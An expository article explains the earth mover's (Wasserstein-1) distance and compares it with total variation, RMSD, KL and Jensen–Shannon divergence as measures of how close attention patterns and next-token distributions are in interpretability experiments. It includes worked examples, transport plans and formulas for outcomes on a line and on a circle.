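# The earth mover's distance (Wasserstein-1) as a measure for comparing model outputs in interpretability experiments

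## Which distributions do interpretability experiments compare, and with what measures?

The earth mover's distance (Wasserstein-1, or W1) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. One distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between outcomes, and W1 is the smallest possible total of the amount moved times the distance it moves. Unlike most common measures, W1 depends on how close the outcomes are to each other, so predicting 8 instead of 7 can give a smaller distance than predicting 900.

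Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. Much of what a language model computes takes the form of a probability distribution. Testing an explanation often means checking whether two distributions are close, and the result depends on the measure used.

### Attention patterns and next-token distributions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The open models tested in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) have vocabularies of 32,768 to 256,000 tokens. Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

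At several points the model has to turn raw scores into probabilities, and it does so with a function called the softmax. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The outputs are always positive and always sum to one.

An attention head uses the softmax to decide how much each token should take from the others. It computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension $d_k$. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the whole operation in its standard form:

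$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax term is the attention pattern, a square table with one row per token. Each row holds the weights the head uses to average the value vectors. In left-to-right models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. Each row still sums to one, so it is a probability distribution over positions.

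For "cat", the last of the five tokens in "The dog chased the cat", a head might produce the row of attention weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1. This head puts most of its weight on the previous token.

A head's attention weights have a fixed total, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to break a head's scores down into interpretable parts, but notes that this does not directly explain the attention pattern, since a token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much attention regardless of its content.

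At the end of the network, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a final softmax turns these logits into the next-token distribution. After "The dog chased the cat", a model might give a probability of 0.30 to "up", 0.25 to "into" and 0.20 to a full stop, with the remaining 0.25 spread over tens of thousands of other tokens.

### What experiments compare

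**A real attention pattern against a predicted one.** Anyone who claims to know what a head does should be able to predict its pattern from the text alone. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, put this to the test by having a language model write short Python programs, each of which takes a sentence and returns an attention matrix $\hat{A}$. They scored each program against the real matrix $A$ by Intersection-over-Union (IoU), which is 1 for a perfect match:

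$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

They then ran the model with the best programs in place of its heads and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, used a simpler kind of prediction that ignores the text. They replaced some heads with fixed patterns partway through training, and the best pattern was the head's own average over many inputs.

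Ablation experiments compare a model's predictions before and after part of the model is removed or overwritten. The simplest method sets the part's output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and not necessarily a neutral one. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average activation over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its activation on a different input, and optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

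In an ablation experiment, the researcher compares the next-token distributions of the intact and ablated models. If each model generates its own long answer, the two stop predicting from the same text once their words differ. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) avoids this by having the intact model generate the answer, running the ablated model on the same text, and averaging the comparison over every token.

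Activation patching, a related method, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran models on pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user dropped hints about race, gender or age. They copied one layer's activation from the hinted run into the neutral run and measured how much of the gap between the two next-token distributions this closed. They then ranked the layers by their contribution to the effect.

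**A full model against a reduced circuit.** A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and of the connections between them, that supposedly does the work on some task. A standard example is the completion of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". The circuit is faithful if it reproduces what the full model does. In *MechRL* (2026), the test consists of running the model on the normal input while overwriting every connection outside the circuit with its activation from a corrupted input. The score rests on the KL divergence (defined below) between the full model's next-token distribution and the circuit's:

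$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cut}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cut}}$ is the divergence with every connection cut, so an empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

### Four measures that match outcome with outcome

Let $p$ and $q$ be two distributions over the same $n$ outcomes.

**Total variation (TV)** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}|p_i - q_i|$$

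It measures the share of probability that is on the wrong outcomes, and it ranges from 0 to 1. *Beyond Facts* (2026) describes it as the smallest amount of probability that must be redistributed to turn one distribution into the other.

**Root-mean-square deviation (RMSD)** is the typical gap between matching entries, with extra weight on the large gaps:

$$\mathrm{RMSD}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - q_i)^2}$$

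For whole attention matrices, the average is over all entries. Li and colleagues use the squared error per entry, which is the square of this quantity.

**KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler) is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over outcomes drawn from $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the divergence, which is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to an outcome that has nonzero probability under $p$. This happens in practice because some methods speed up attention by keeping only the $k$ largest weights in a row and setting the rest to zero. The divergence from the full row to the shortened one is infinite, so *A Mathematical Theory of Top-$k$ Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) uses the divergence from the shortened row to the full one.

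**Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD)** avoids both difficulties by comparing each distribution with their midpoint $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Yan and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. In their experiments, the first token of a film title could be quite likely after a hinted conversation and almost impossible after a neutral one, which can make the KL divergence arbitrarily large.

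In all four formulas $p_i$ meets only $q_i$, the probability of the very same outcome. Nothing in them registers whether outcome 3 is next door to outcome 4 or a long way off. Suppose two researchers try to predict the attention row from the earlier example:

| | The | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real row | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Prediction A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
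| Prediction B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Prediction A puts the peak one token too early, and prediction B puts it three tokens too early. Compared with the real row, both have a TV of 0.50, an RMSD of 0.32, a KL divergence of 0.90 and a JSD of 0.20. Shuffling the columns would not change any of these numbers.

IoU behaves in the same way. When all rows sum to one, it equals $(1-\mathrm{TV})/(1+\mathrm{TV})$, with TV averaged over the rows, so it is total variation on another scale. An IoU of 0.70, the best median that Hayes and colleagues report for their programs, corresponds to an average TV of about 0.18.

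The tie between A and B is a defect if the claim under test is that the head attends a token or two back, because A is then nearly right and B is not. The tie is correct if the claim is that the head fetches the word "the", because "chased" is then the wrong word and A should get no credit for being close.

### Who chooses the measure

In practice, the experimenter chooses the measure. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, switch off attention from a given layer onward and ask at what depth the model's output stops changing. Their definition needs a distance between output distributions, and they call the exact choice "experiment-dependent". In the clearest case it is KL divergence, but it can be another measure, such as the sum of absolute differences (twice the total variation distance), if the experimenter specifies it. The experimenter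 also chooses the tolerance below which an output counts as unchanged. Their own experiments track the gap between the two highest logits, the entropy of the prediction (how spread out it is) and the rank of the token that originally came first, none of which is a distance between distributions.

The position is similar for circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, describe circuit metrics as "largely not standardized". They define faithfulness as

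$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ the full model, $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated, and $m$ a number read off the output. For $m$ they take the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, while conceding that no choice is perfect. This score depends on two tokens and disregards the rest of the vocabulary.

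KL divergence is probably the most common measure in recent intervention studies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) computes it from the full model to the circuit at the final position of the prompt. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports median divergences between circuit and full model of 0.048 on the Mary-and-John task and 0.254 on an agreement task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) restricts the sum to the 100 highest logits and also reports the share of prompts on which the two models rank the same token highest. Ferrara used the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far each intervention had shifted a model's predictions.

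Other studies use only a small part of the distribution. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses the difference in probability between answers, such as singular and plural verbs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checks only whether the circuit picks the same answer as the full model, and separately counts the prompts that the full model gets wrong.

The choice of measure matters more in some experiments than in others. When Yan and colleagues replaced JSD with TV or a symmetric version of KL, 7 to 9 of their top 10 layers stayed the same. Li and colleagues saw a larger effect when they selected heads to freeze. With a quarter of the heads frozen and a context of about 4,000 tokens, perplexity rose by 0.67% when they selected heads by squared error and by 1.07% when they selected them by KL divergence. Squared error did better in all six settings they tried.

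Results also depend on choices outside the measure's formula, such as whether to keep or drop the attention sink, which papers rarely report. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, found that changing this choice reversed between 17% and 47% of judgments about which of two heads was more similar to a third.

Unlike these alternatives, W1 takes into account how close outcomes are to each other. It has been used on attention before: *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) applies it to the positions a translation model attends to, on the grounds that it responds to where the attention lies and entropy-based measures do not. To use W1, the experimenter must first define a distance between outcomes. There is an obvious one for positions in a sentence or answers on a numerical scale,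 but not for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Even an obvious distance may have nothing to do with what the model is computing, so anyone considering W1 has to decide when nearness between outcomes should count.

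## What does the earth mover's distance measure?

If one distribution is piles of earth on the possible outcomes, and the other is holes in the same ground with the same total volume, the earth mover's distance is the least work needed to fill the holes. In *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000) define a unit of work as moving one unit of earth by one unit of distance.

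When the earth being moved is probability, the total amount is always 1. The earth mover's distance separates the two predicted attention rows that tied on TV, RMSD, KL divergence and JSD. Prediction A put 0.5 of the attention one token away from its correct position, so the work is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Prediction B put the same amount three tokens away, so the work is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

### Transport plans and the ground metric

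The experimenter has to choose the ground metric $d(i,j)$, which is the distance between two single outcomes. For positions in a sentence, it can be the number of steps between them, $|i-j|$. Rubner and colleagues compared the colours of images, using a colour space in which short distances match how different two colours look to people.

A transport plan is a table of how much probability moves from each outcome to each other outcome. Write $\pi_{ij}$ for the amount that goes from $i$ to $j$, with $\pi_{ii}$ for the amount that stays put. No entry can be negative. Row $i$ must add up to $p_i$, because all the probability at $i$ has to end up somewhere, and column $j$ must add up to $q_j$. W1 is the cost of the cheapest such plan:

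$$W_1(p,q) = \min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j} d(i,j)\,\pi_{ij}$$

If any two different outcomes are exactly 1 apart, this is just total variation.

As an example, take five positions in a row, one unit apart, with $p = (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0)$ and $q = (0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1)$. Here $q$ is $p$ shifted one place to the right. One plan moves everything by one step:

| From \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total ($p$) |
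|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total ($q$) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

Every piece travels a distance of 1, so the plan costs 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.

Another valid plan splits the probability at each position in the proportions of $q$, so that $\pi_{ij} = p_i q_j$. The rows and columns still have the right sums, but some of the probability travels further than necessary, and the total of probability times distance is 1.2. A third plan leaves in place the 0.4 that $p$ and $q$ have in common. It moves 0.4 from position 2 to 3, 0.1 from 2 to 4, and 0.1 from 1 to 5. Less probability moves, but some of it goes further, and the total is again 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.

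Peyré and Cuturi (2018) point out in *Computational Optimal Transport* that the optimal plan is generally not unique when it minimizes the average distance probability moves, as in W1. W1 still has a single value, but a researcher should not read much into which piece of probability went where.

The 1 in "Wasserstein-1" is the exponent applied to the distances. Wasserstein-2 squares the distances before adding them up and then takes the square root of the sum, which gives long moves more weight. The two plans in the example tie under plain distance, but with squared distances the total is still 1 for the one-step plan and 2.4 for the plan that leaves 0.4 in place. According to Peyré and Cuturi, plain distance is usually more robust to outliers and noise.

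### Where it comes from

Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781, in a memoir on excavations and embankments. In Monge's version, all the earth at one place has to go to the same destination. Such a plan may not exist, since one pile cannot fill two holes without being split. Leonid Kantorovich allowed splitting in 1942, and the table of $\pi_{ij}$ is his formulation. He and others who worked on the problem around that time had practical logistics in mind, such as supplying factories from warehouses. "Wasserstein" is a German spelling of the surname of Leonid Vaserstein, who used the distance in work on random processes in 1969.

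Peleg, Werman and Rom brought the idea to computer vision in 1989. They compared grey-scale images by treating each pixel as a stack of pebbles and matching the pebbles of one image to those of the other. Rubner and colleagues developed this into a way of searching an image collection by colour or texture, and called it the "earth mover's distance", a name Jorge Stolfi suggested. They objected that the usual measures can treat two nearly identical shades as entirely different.

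The earth mover's distance did best in most of their colour tests, with some exceptions. In one, they sorted colours into coarse bins and searched 20,000 photographs for brown horses in green fields. A doubled form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence retrieved more of the right pictures than the earth mover's distance. They attributed this to the centres of coarse bins being so far apart that the distances between them have little perceptual meaning. With finer bins, the earth mover's distance did better. The earth mover's distance therefore seems to help only as far as the ground metric is meaningful.

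### The formula for outcomes on a line

For most ground metrics, finding the optimal transport plan takes a computer search. When the outcomes lie on a line, a short formula replaces the search. The formula comes from working out how much probability must cross each gap between neighbouring outcomes.

Let $P_k = p_1 + \dots + p_k$ be the cumulative distribution of $p$, and let $Q_k$ be the same for $q$. Turning $p$ into $q$ changes the total probability at positions $1$ through $k$ from $P_k$ to $Q_k$, so at least $|P_k - Q_k|$ has to cross the gap between positions $k$ and $k+1$, moving right if $P_k$ is larger and left if it is smaller.

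A piece of probability that moves from $i$ to $j$ crosses $|i-j|$ gaps. A plan's total work (probability times distance) is therefore the sum of the amounts that cross each gap, and it is never less than the sum of the $|P_k - Q_k|$.

To reach that minimum, work from the left. Send the leftmost probability in $p$ to the leftmost position that still needs some, then carry on with the next. The pieces keep their order, so no two of them ever cross a gap in opposite directions, and exactly $|P_k - Q_k|$ crosses each one. Hence, for $n$ positions one unit apart:

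$$W_1(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}|P_k - Q_k|$$

For the five positions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $q$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Running total $P$ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total $Q$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Absolute difference | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The differences add up to exactly 1, so the one-step plan is as cheap as any plan can be.

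If the outcomes are unevenly spaced, each term is multiplied by the width of its gap. With possible answers of 1, 2, 5 and 10, the last term is multiplied by 5, the gap between 5 and 10. For a continuous quantity, the sum becomes the area between the two cumulative curves.

Rubner and colleagues note that vision researchers had been using this sum since the 1980s and called it "match distance". The sum works only in one dimension, because points in a plane have no natural order in which to keep a running total.

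### Units, and why it is a true metric

Since the total probability is 1, W1 is the average distance that probability travels under the optimal plan. It has the units of the ground metric, which might be tokens, days or dollars. Switching from days to hours multiplies W1 by 24.

A W1 value is hard to interpret without knowing the maximum possible value. With five positions the maximum is 4, so a distance of 1 is a quarter of it. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same distance is about a thousandth of the maximum. W1 is also an average, so it doesn't show how the movement is distributed. Moving all the probability by one token gives a W1 of 1, and so does moving 1% of it by 100 tokens.

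Peyré and Cuturi prove that W1 is a true metric whenever the ground metric is one. There are three conditions, and W1 inherits each of them from the distances between single outcomes:

- **Zero only for identical distributions.** If $p$ and $q$ differ, some probability has to move over a positive distance.
- **Symmetry.** Any plan from $p$ to $q$ works in reverse at the same cost.
- **The triangle inequality**, $W_1(p,q) \le W_1(p,r) + W_1(r,q)$. One way to get from $p$ to $q$ is to follow the cheapest plan from $p$ to $r$ and then the cheapest plan from $r$ to $q$. Sending each piece straight to its final place costs no more than the detour, and the best direct plan may be cheaper still.

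The triangle inequality is useful when one approximation approximates another. Suppose a model predicts people's ages. If a circuit's predictions are within 0.2 years of the full model's, and a hand-written rule's are within 0.3 years of the circuit's, then the rule's are within 0.5 years of the full model's. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so its values can't be added in this way to get a bound.

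In *Interpretable Model Summaries Using the Wasserstein Distance*, Dunipace and Trippa (2020) choose this family of distances partly because it satisfies the triangle inequality. They approximate a black-box model with a small linear model whose predictions are close to the original's in Wasserstein distance. They concede that there is "nothing special about the Wasserstein distance for interpretability per se", and use it simply to measure how close two predictive distributions are.

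The formulas given here assume that both distributions have the same total. The original definition by Rubner and colleagues also allows unequal totals. The distance is then the least work needed to move as much earth as possible, divided by the amount moved, and it is no longer a metric. An attention row stops summing to 1 when its attention sink is deleted, so a researcher who drops the sink has to rescale both rows before applying these formulas.

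W1 also remains informative when two distributions share no outcomes. If $p$ puts all its probability on outcome $x$ and $q$ puts all of its probability on $y$, only one transport plan exists, and W1 equals $d(x,y)$. W1 is 1 if the outcomes are positions 3 and 4, and 37 if they are positions 3 and 40, while the KL divergence is infinite in both cases. Dunipace and Trippa value this property because samples from two different models rarely coincide. Total variation is also defined in such cases, although they suggest otherwise, but it equals 1 however far apart the outcomes are. On a finite set of outcomes, W1 is always finite because it cannot exceed the largest ground distance.

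### The dual form: comparing averages

There is a second way to define W1, which involves no plans. Let $f$ be a function that gives every outcome a number and changes by at most one per unit of distance, so that $|f(i)-f(j)| \le d(i,j)$. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. W1 is the largest difference that any such function can show between its average under $q$ and its average under $p$:

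$$W_1(p,q) = \max_{f}\left(\sum_i f(i)\,q_i - \sum_i f(i)\,p_i\right)$$

The difference cannot be larger than W1. Moving an amount $m$ of probability from $i$ to $j$ changes the average of $f$ by at most $m \times d(i,j)$, which is the cost of the move. A whole plan therefore changes the average by at most its total cost, and the lowest total cost of any plan is W1.

A general theorem of linear programming implies that some function reaches W1. Peyré and Cuturi explain the theorem with the example of a haulage firm. The firm charges one price to collect a unit of goods from each warehouse and another to deliver it to each factory. The customer accepts if, on every route, the two prices add up to no more than the cost of shipping a unit directly. By the theorem, the highest total bill the firm can obtain is exactly the cost of the customer's cheapest plan. When the shipping cost is a distance,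 a single function $f$ can supply both price lists, with opposite signs.

In the five-position example, the function is $f(x) = x$, the position itself. The average position is 2.3 under $p$ and 3.3 under $q$, a difference of 1. Any allowed function gives a lower bound on W1, and any plan gives an upper bound. Here both bounds are 1, so W1 is 1, which confirms the answer without using the formula for distributions on a line.

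On a number line $f(x) = x$ is always allowed, so **the means of two distributions differ by at most W1**. The difference in means equals W1 when all the movement is in one direction. Otherwise the means can be close even when W1 is large. If $p$ puts everything on position 3 and $q$ puts half on position 1 and half on position 5, both means are 3, but W1 is 2. The function $|x-3|$, the distance from the middle, has mean 0 under $p$ and 2 under $q$. Rubner and colleagues prove the same bound in several dimensions and use it to save time in image search, skipping the full calculation when an image's average colour is already too far from the one they are searching for.

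The bound extends to any quantity whose rate of change with the outcome is limited. Suppose an ablation shifts a model's predicted delivery times by a W1 of 0.2 days. The mean prediction has then moved by at most 0.2 days. If each day of delay costs $50, the expected cost has changed by at most $10.

A small W1 does not guarantee a small change in a quantity that jumps at a threshold. If the ablation moves all the probability from 4.99 days to 5.01 days, W1 is only 0.02 days, but the probability of missing a five-day deadline rises from 0 to 1.

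### Outcomes on a circle

Some outcomes have an order but no beginning or end, such as days of the week, hours of the day or compass directions. Sunday is next to Monday, so a sensible ground metric for days of the week is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around: $d(i,j) = \min(|i-j|,\, 7-|i-j|)$.

The formula for a line then gives wrong answers. Hundrieser, Klatt and Munk (2021), in *The Statistics of Circular Optimal Transport*, trace the problem to the running totals, which need a starting point that a circle does not have. Counting what crosses each gap still works, but there is now a seventh gap, between Sunday and Monday. Let $\alpha$ be the net amount of probability that crosses it backwards, from Monday to Sunday. The amount that crosses forwards after day $k$ is then $P_k - Q_k - \alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ is free, since changing it just sends extra probability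 all the way round the circle, and the cheapest choice gives W1:

$$W_1(p,q) = \min_{\alpha}\sum_{k=1}^{7}|P_k - Q_k - \alpha|$$

The best $\alpha$ is the median of the seven differences $P_k - Q_k$. *Transportation Distances on the Circle and Applications* (Delon, Rabin and Gousseau, 2009) shows that one can also cut the circle at each day in turn, apply the formula for a line, and keep the smallest result.

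Suppose a model is asked when a shop will be busiest. Before an ablation it is split evenly between Saturday and Sunday, and afterwards between Sunday and Monday:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ($p$) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After ($q$) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $P_k - Q_k$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

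Treating the week as a line from Monday to Sunday gives a distance of 2.5, because half the probability has to move back five days, from Saturday to Monday. The median of the seven cumulative differences is −0.5. Subtracting it from each difference leaves five zeros and two values of 0.5, so the distance on the circle is 1, which is correct for a prediction that has moved one day later.

The bound on the means fails here. With Monday as day 1 and Sunday as day 7, the mean drops from 6.5 to 4, a change of 2.5. The day number is not an allowed function on the circle because it jumps by 6 between Sunday and Monday, which are neighbours.

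Lines and circles are both simple networks, and Peyré and Cuturi give the version of W1 for networks in general. The ground metric is the length of the shortest path between two nodes. W1 is the smallest total, over all flows along the edges that turn $p$ into $q$, where the total is the sum over edges of the probability moved times the edge's length. On a line or any other tree, the probability on either side of an edge determines the flow along it. On a circle, the flow along one edge has to be chosen, and that determines the rest. Each additional loop adds another such choice, and beyond the simplest cases the calculation needs a general solver.

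## How does it differ from total variation and root-mean-square deviation?

W1, TV and RMSD can disagree about which of two predictions is better. Suppose an attention head reads a text of 100 tokens and puts all its weight on position 10. Prediction A puts all the weight on position 11, while prediction B puts 90% on position 10 and 10% on position 60.

| | TV | RMSD | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A: everything one token off | 1 | 0.141 | 1 |
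| Candidate B: a tenth of it 50 tokens off | 0.1 | 0.014 | 5 |

By TV and RMSD, A is ten times worse than B. By W1, B is five times worse than A.

The TV result is the relevant one if the experiment is meant to test whether the prediction picks out the right tokens. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give an equivalent definition of TV as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Under B, no event's probability changes by more than 0.1, whether the event is "the head reads position 10" or "the head reads a verb". Under A, the probability of reading position 10 goes from 1 to 0, so if position 10 holds "not" and position 11 holds "happy", A has the head reading the wrong word every time.

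The W1 result is the relevant one if the experiment is meant to measure how far off the prediction is on average. Suppose the 100 positions are ages, and the model assigns all its probability to age 10. An explanation that assigns all its probability to 11 is off by one year. An explanation that assigns 90% to 10 and 10% to 60 has an average error of five years, even though it is usually exactly right.

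An experimenter may consider all errors beyond a certain size equally bad, and can express this by capping the ground metric. If every distance above 5 counts as 5, the W1 of A is still 1 but that of B falls to 0.5, so A is worse again. The ranking changes at a cap of 10. With a cap of 1, W1 equals TV.

### Total variation as a special case, and the bounds it gives

To see why, set the distance between any two different outcomes to 1. A transport plan then costs exactly the amount of probability it moves, which is 1 minus the amount it leaves in place. At most $\min(p_i,q_i)$ can stay at outcome $i$, because only $p_i$ starts there and only $q_i$ can end there. The cheapest plan leaves all this shared probability where it is and moves the rest, so

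$$W_1(p,q) = 1 - \sum_i \min(p_i,q_i)$$

If two distributions give an outcome probabilities $a$ and $b$, the probability they share there is $\min(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) - \tfrac{1}{2}|a-b|$. Over all outcomes, the first term adds up to 1 and the second to TV, so the total shared probability is $1-\mathrm{TV}$. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) calls this Scheffé's identity. When every two distinct outcomes are distance 1 apart, W1 is the probability that isn't shared, so it equals TV.

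The same reasoning limits how far W1 and TV can diverge under any other ground metric. Let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest distance between two different outcomes and $d_{\max}$ the largest. Then

$$d_{\min}\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\le\; W_1(p,q) \;\le\; d_{\max}\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

The lower bound holds because every plan must move at least TV of probability, and every piece that moves travels at least $d_{\min}$. For the upper bound, consider the plan that leaves the shared probability in place. It moves exactly TV, and no piece travels further than $d_{\max}$, so its total of probability times distance is at most $d_{\max} \cdot \mathrm{TV}$. The earth mover's distance is the minimum of this total over all plans, so it can't be larger. Gibbs and Su prove both bounds this way.

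On 100 positions, W1 is therefore between 1 and 99 times TV. W1 equals TV for candidate A and is 50 times TV for B, about halfway between the limits. On a five-point rating scale, W1 is at most four times TV, so the choice between the two measures matters less. With two possible answers, W1 is TV times the distance between the answers.

The bounds can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. A prediction of exactly 5 days and one of 5.001 days have a TV of 1 and a W1 of 0.001, and moving them closer together would shrink W1 further while TV stayed at 1. Gibbs and Su cite an opposite example, in which distance has no upper limit. All the probability starts on 0, and a share $1/n$ moves to the number $n$. W1 is then 1 for every $n$, while TV is $1/n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

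**The ratio of W1 to TV is the average distance that the misplaced probability must move.** This is because some optimal plan always leaves the shared probability in place. If a plan moves some probability into an outcome and other probability out of it, moving the incoming probability directly to the final destination doesn't increase the total probability times distance, by the triangle inequality. W1 is therefore TV times the average distance, which is 1 × 1 for A and 0.1 × 50 for B. Reporting both TV and W1 shows how much probability is misplaced and how far it must move on average.

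Blurring is another way to make TV depend on distance. If the probability at each position is spread evenly over the 19 positions centred on it, the truth and candidate A overlap almost entirely, and their TV falls from 1 to 0.05. The TV for B stays at 0.1 because positions 10 and 60 are too far apart for their blurred probability to overlap, so B is now worse than A, as it is under W1. With a window of $w$ positions, the blurred TV is never more than $W_1/w$, and *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) lists a similar bound for smooth blurring. The experimenter still has to choose the window, which sets how close two positions must be to count as near.

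### Two faults of RMSD

**RMSD shrinks as the number of outcomes grows.** The squared differences between two distributions never add up to more than 2, and RMSD divides that sum by the number of outcomes $n$ before taking the root. Its maximum is therefore $\sqrt{2/n}$:

| Number of outcomes | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible RMSD | 0.632 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.0045 |

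Candidate A has the largest possible RMSD for 100 positions. With 1,000 positions, the same mistake would give an RMSD of 0.045, which looks like a good fit to anyone who doesn't know the maximum. For attention matrices, RMSD also depends on whether the average includes the entries above the diagonal, which are zero in both matrices. Including them divides RMSD by about 1.4 in a long text.

RMSD's range depends on the number of outcomes, $n$. This doesn't matter when every comparison has the same $n$, as when Li and colleagues ranked heads on the same inputs. Multiplying RMSD by $\sqrt{n/2}$ removes the dependence and gives a score from 0 to 1.

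**RMSD is much lower for a scattered error than for a concentrated one with the same TV.** Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over positions 1 to 50, and the prediction spreads it evenly over positions 51 to 100. The two distributions don't overlap, so TV is 1, as it is for candidate A. Each of the 100 entries is off by 0.02, so RMSD is 0.02, which is a seventh of A's RMSD and close to the 0.014 of candidate B, which gets 90% of the distribution right. W1 for the spread-out prediction is 50 tokens.

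The problem gets worse as the number of outcomes grows. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues point out in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) that two distributions over $n$ outcomes can have a Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ even when they have no outcomes in common. RMSD divides this distance by $\sqrt{n}$. Two distributions spread evenly over opposite halves of a 100,000-token vocabulary have an RMSD of 0.00002. If each instead put all its probability on a different single token, the RMSD would be 0.0045, more than 200 times larger.

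These two extremes give the general relation between the measures:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}}\cdot\mathrm{RMSD} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \tfrac{n}{2}\cdot\mathrm{RMSD}$$

With 100 outcomes, TV is between 7 and 50 times RMSD. With 100,000, it is between 224 and 50,000 times RMSD, so you can infer very little about TV from RMSD alone.

Squaring does have an advantage, however, because RMSD reflects how an error is spread across outcomes and TV does not. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions with the uniform distribution over ten outcomes. One puts 0.6 on a single outcome and 0.1 on each of four others, and the other puts 0.2 on each of five. Both have a TV of 0.5 from uniform. The first is more lopsided, and it has the higher KL divergence (1.08 against 0.69) and the higher RMSD (0.17 against 0.10).

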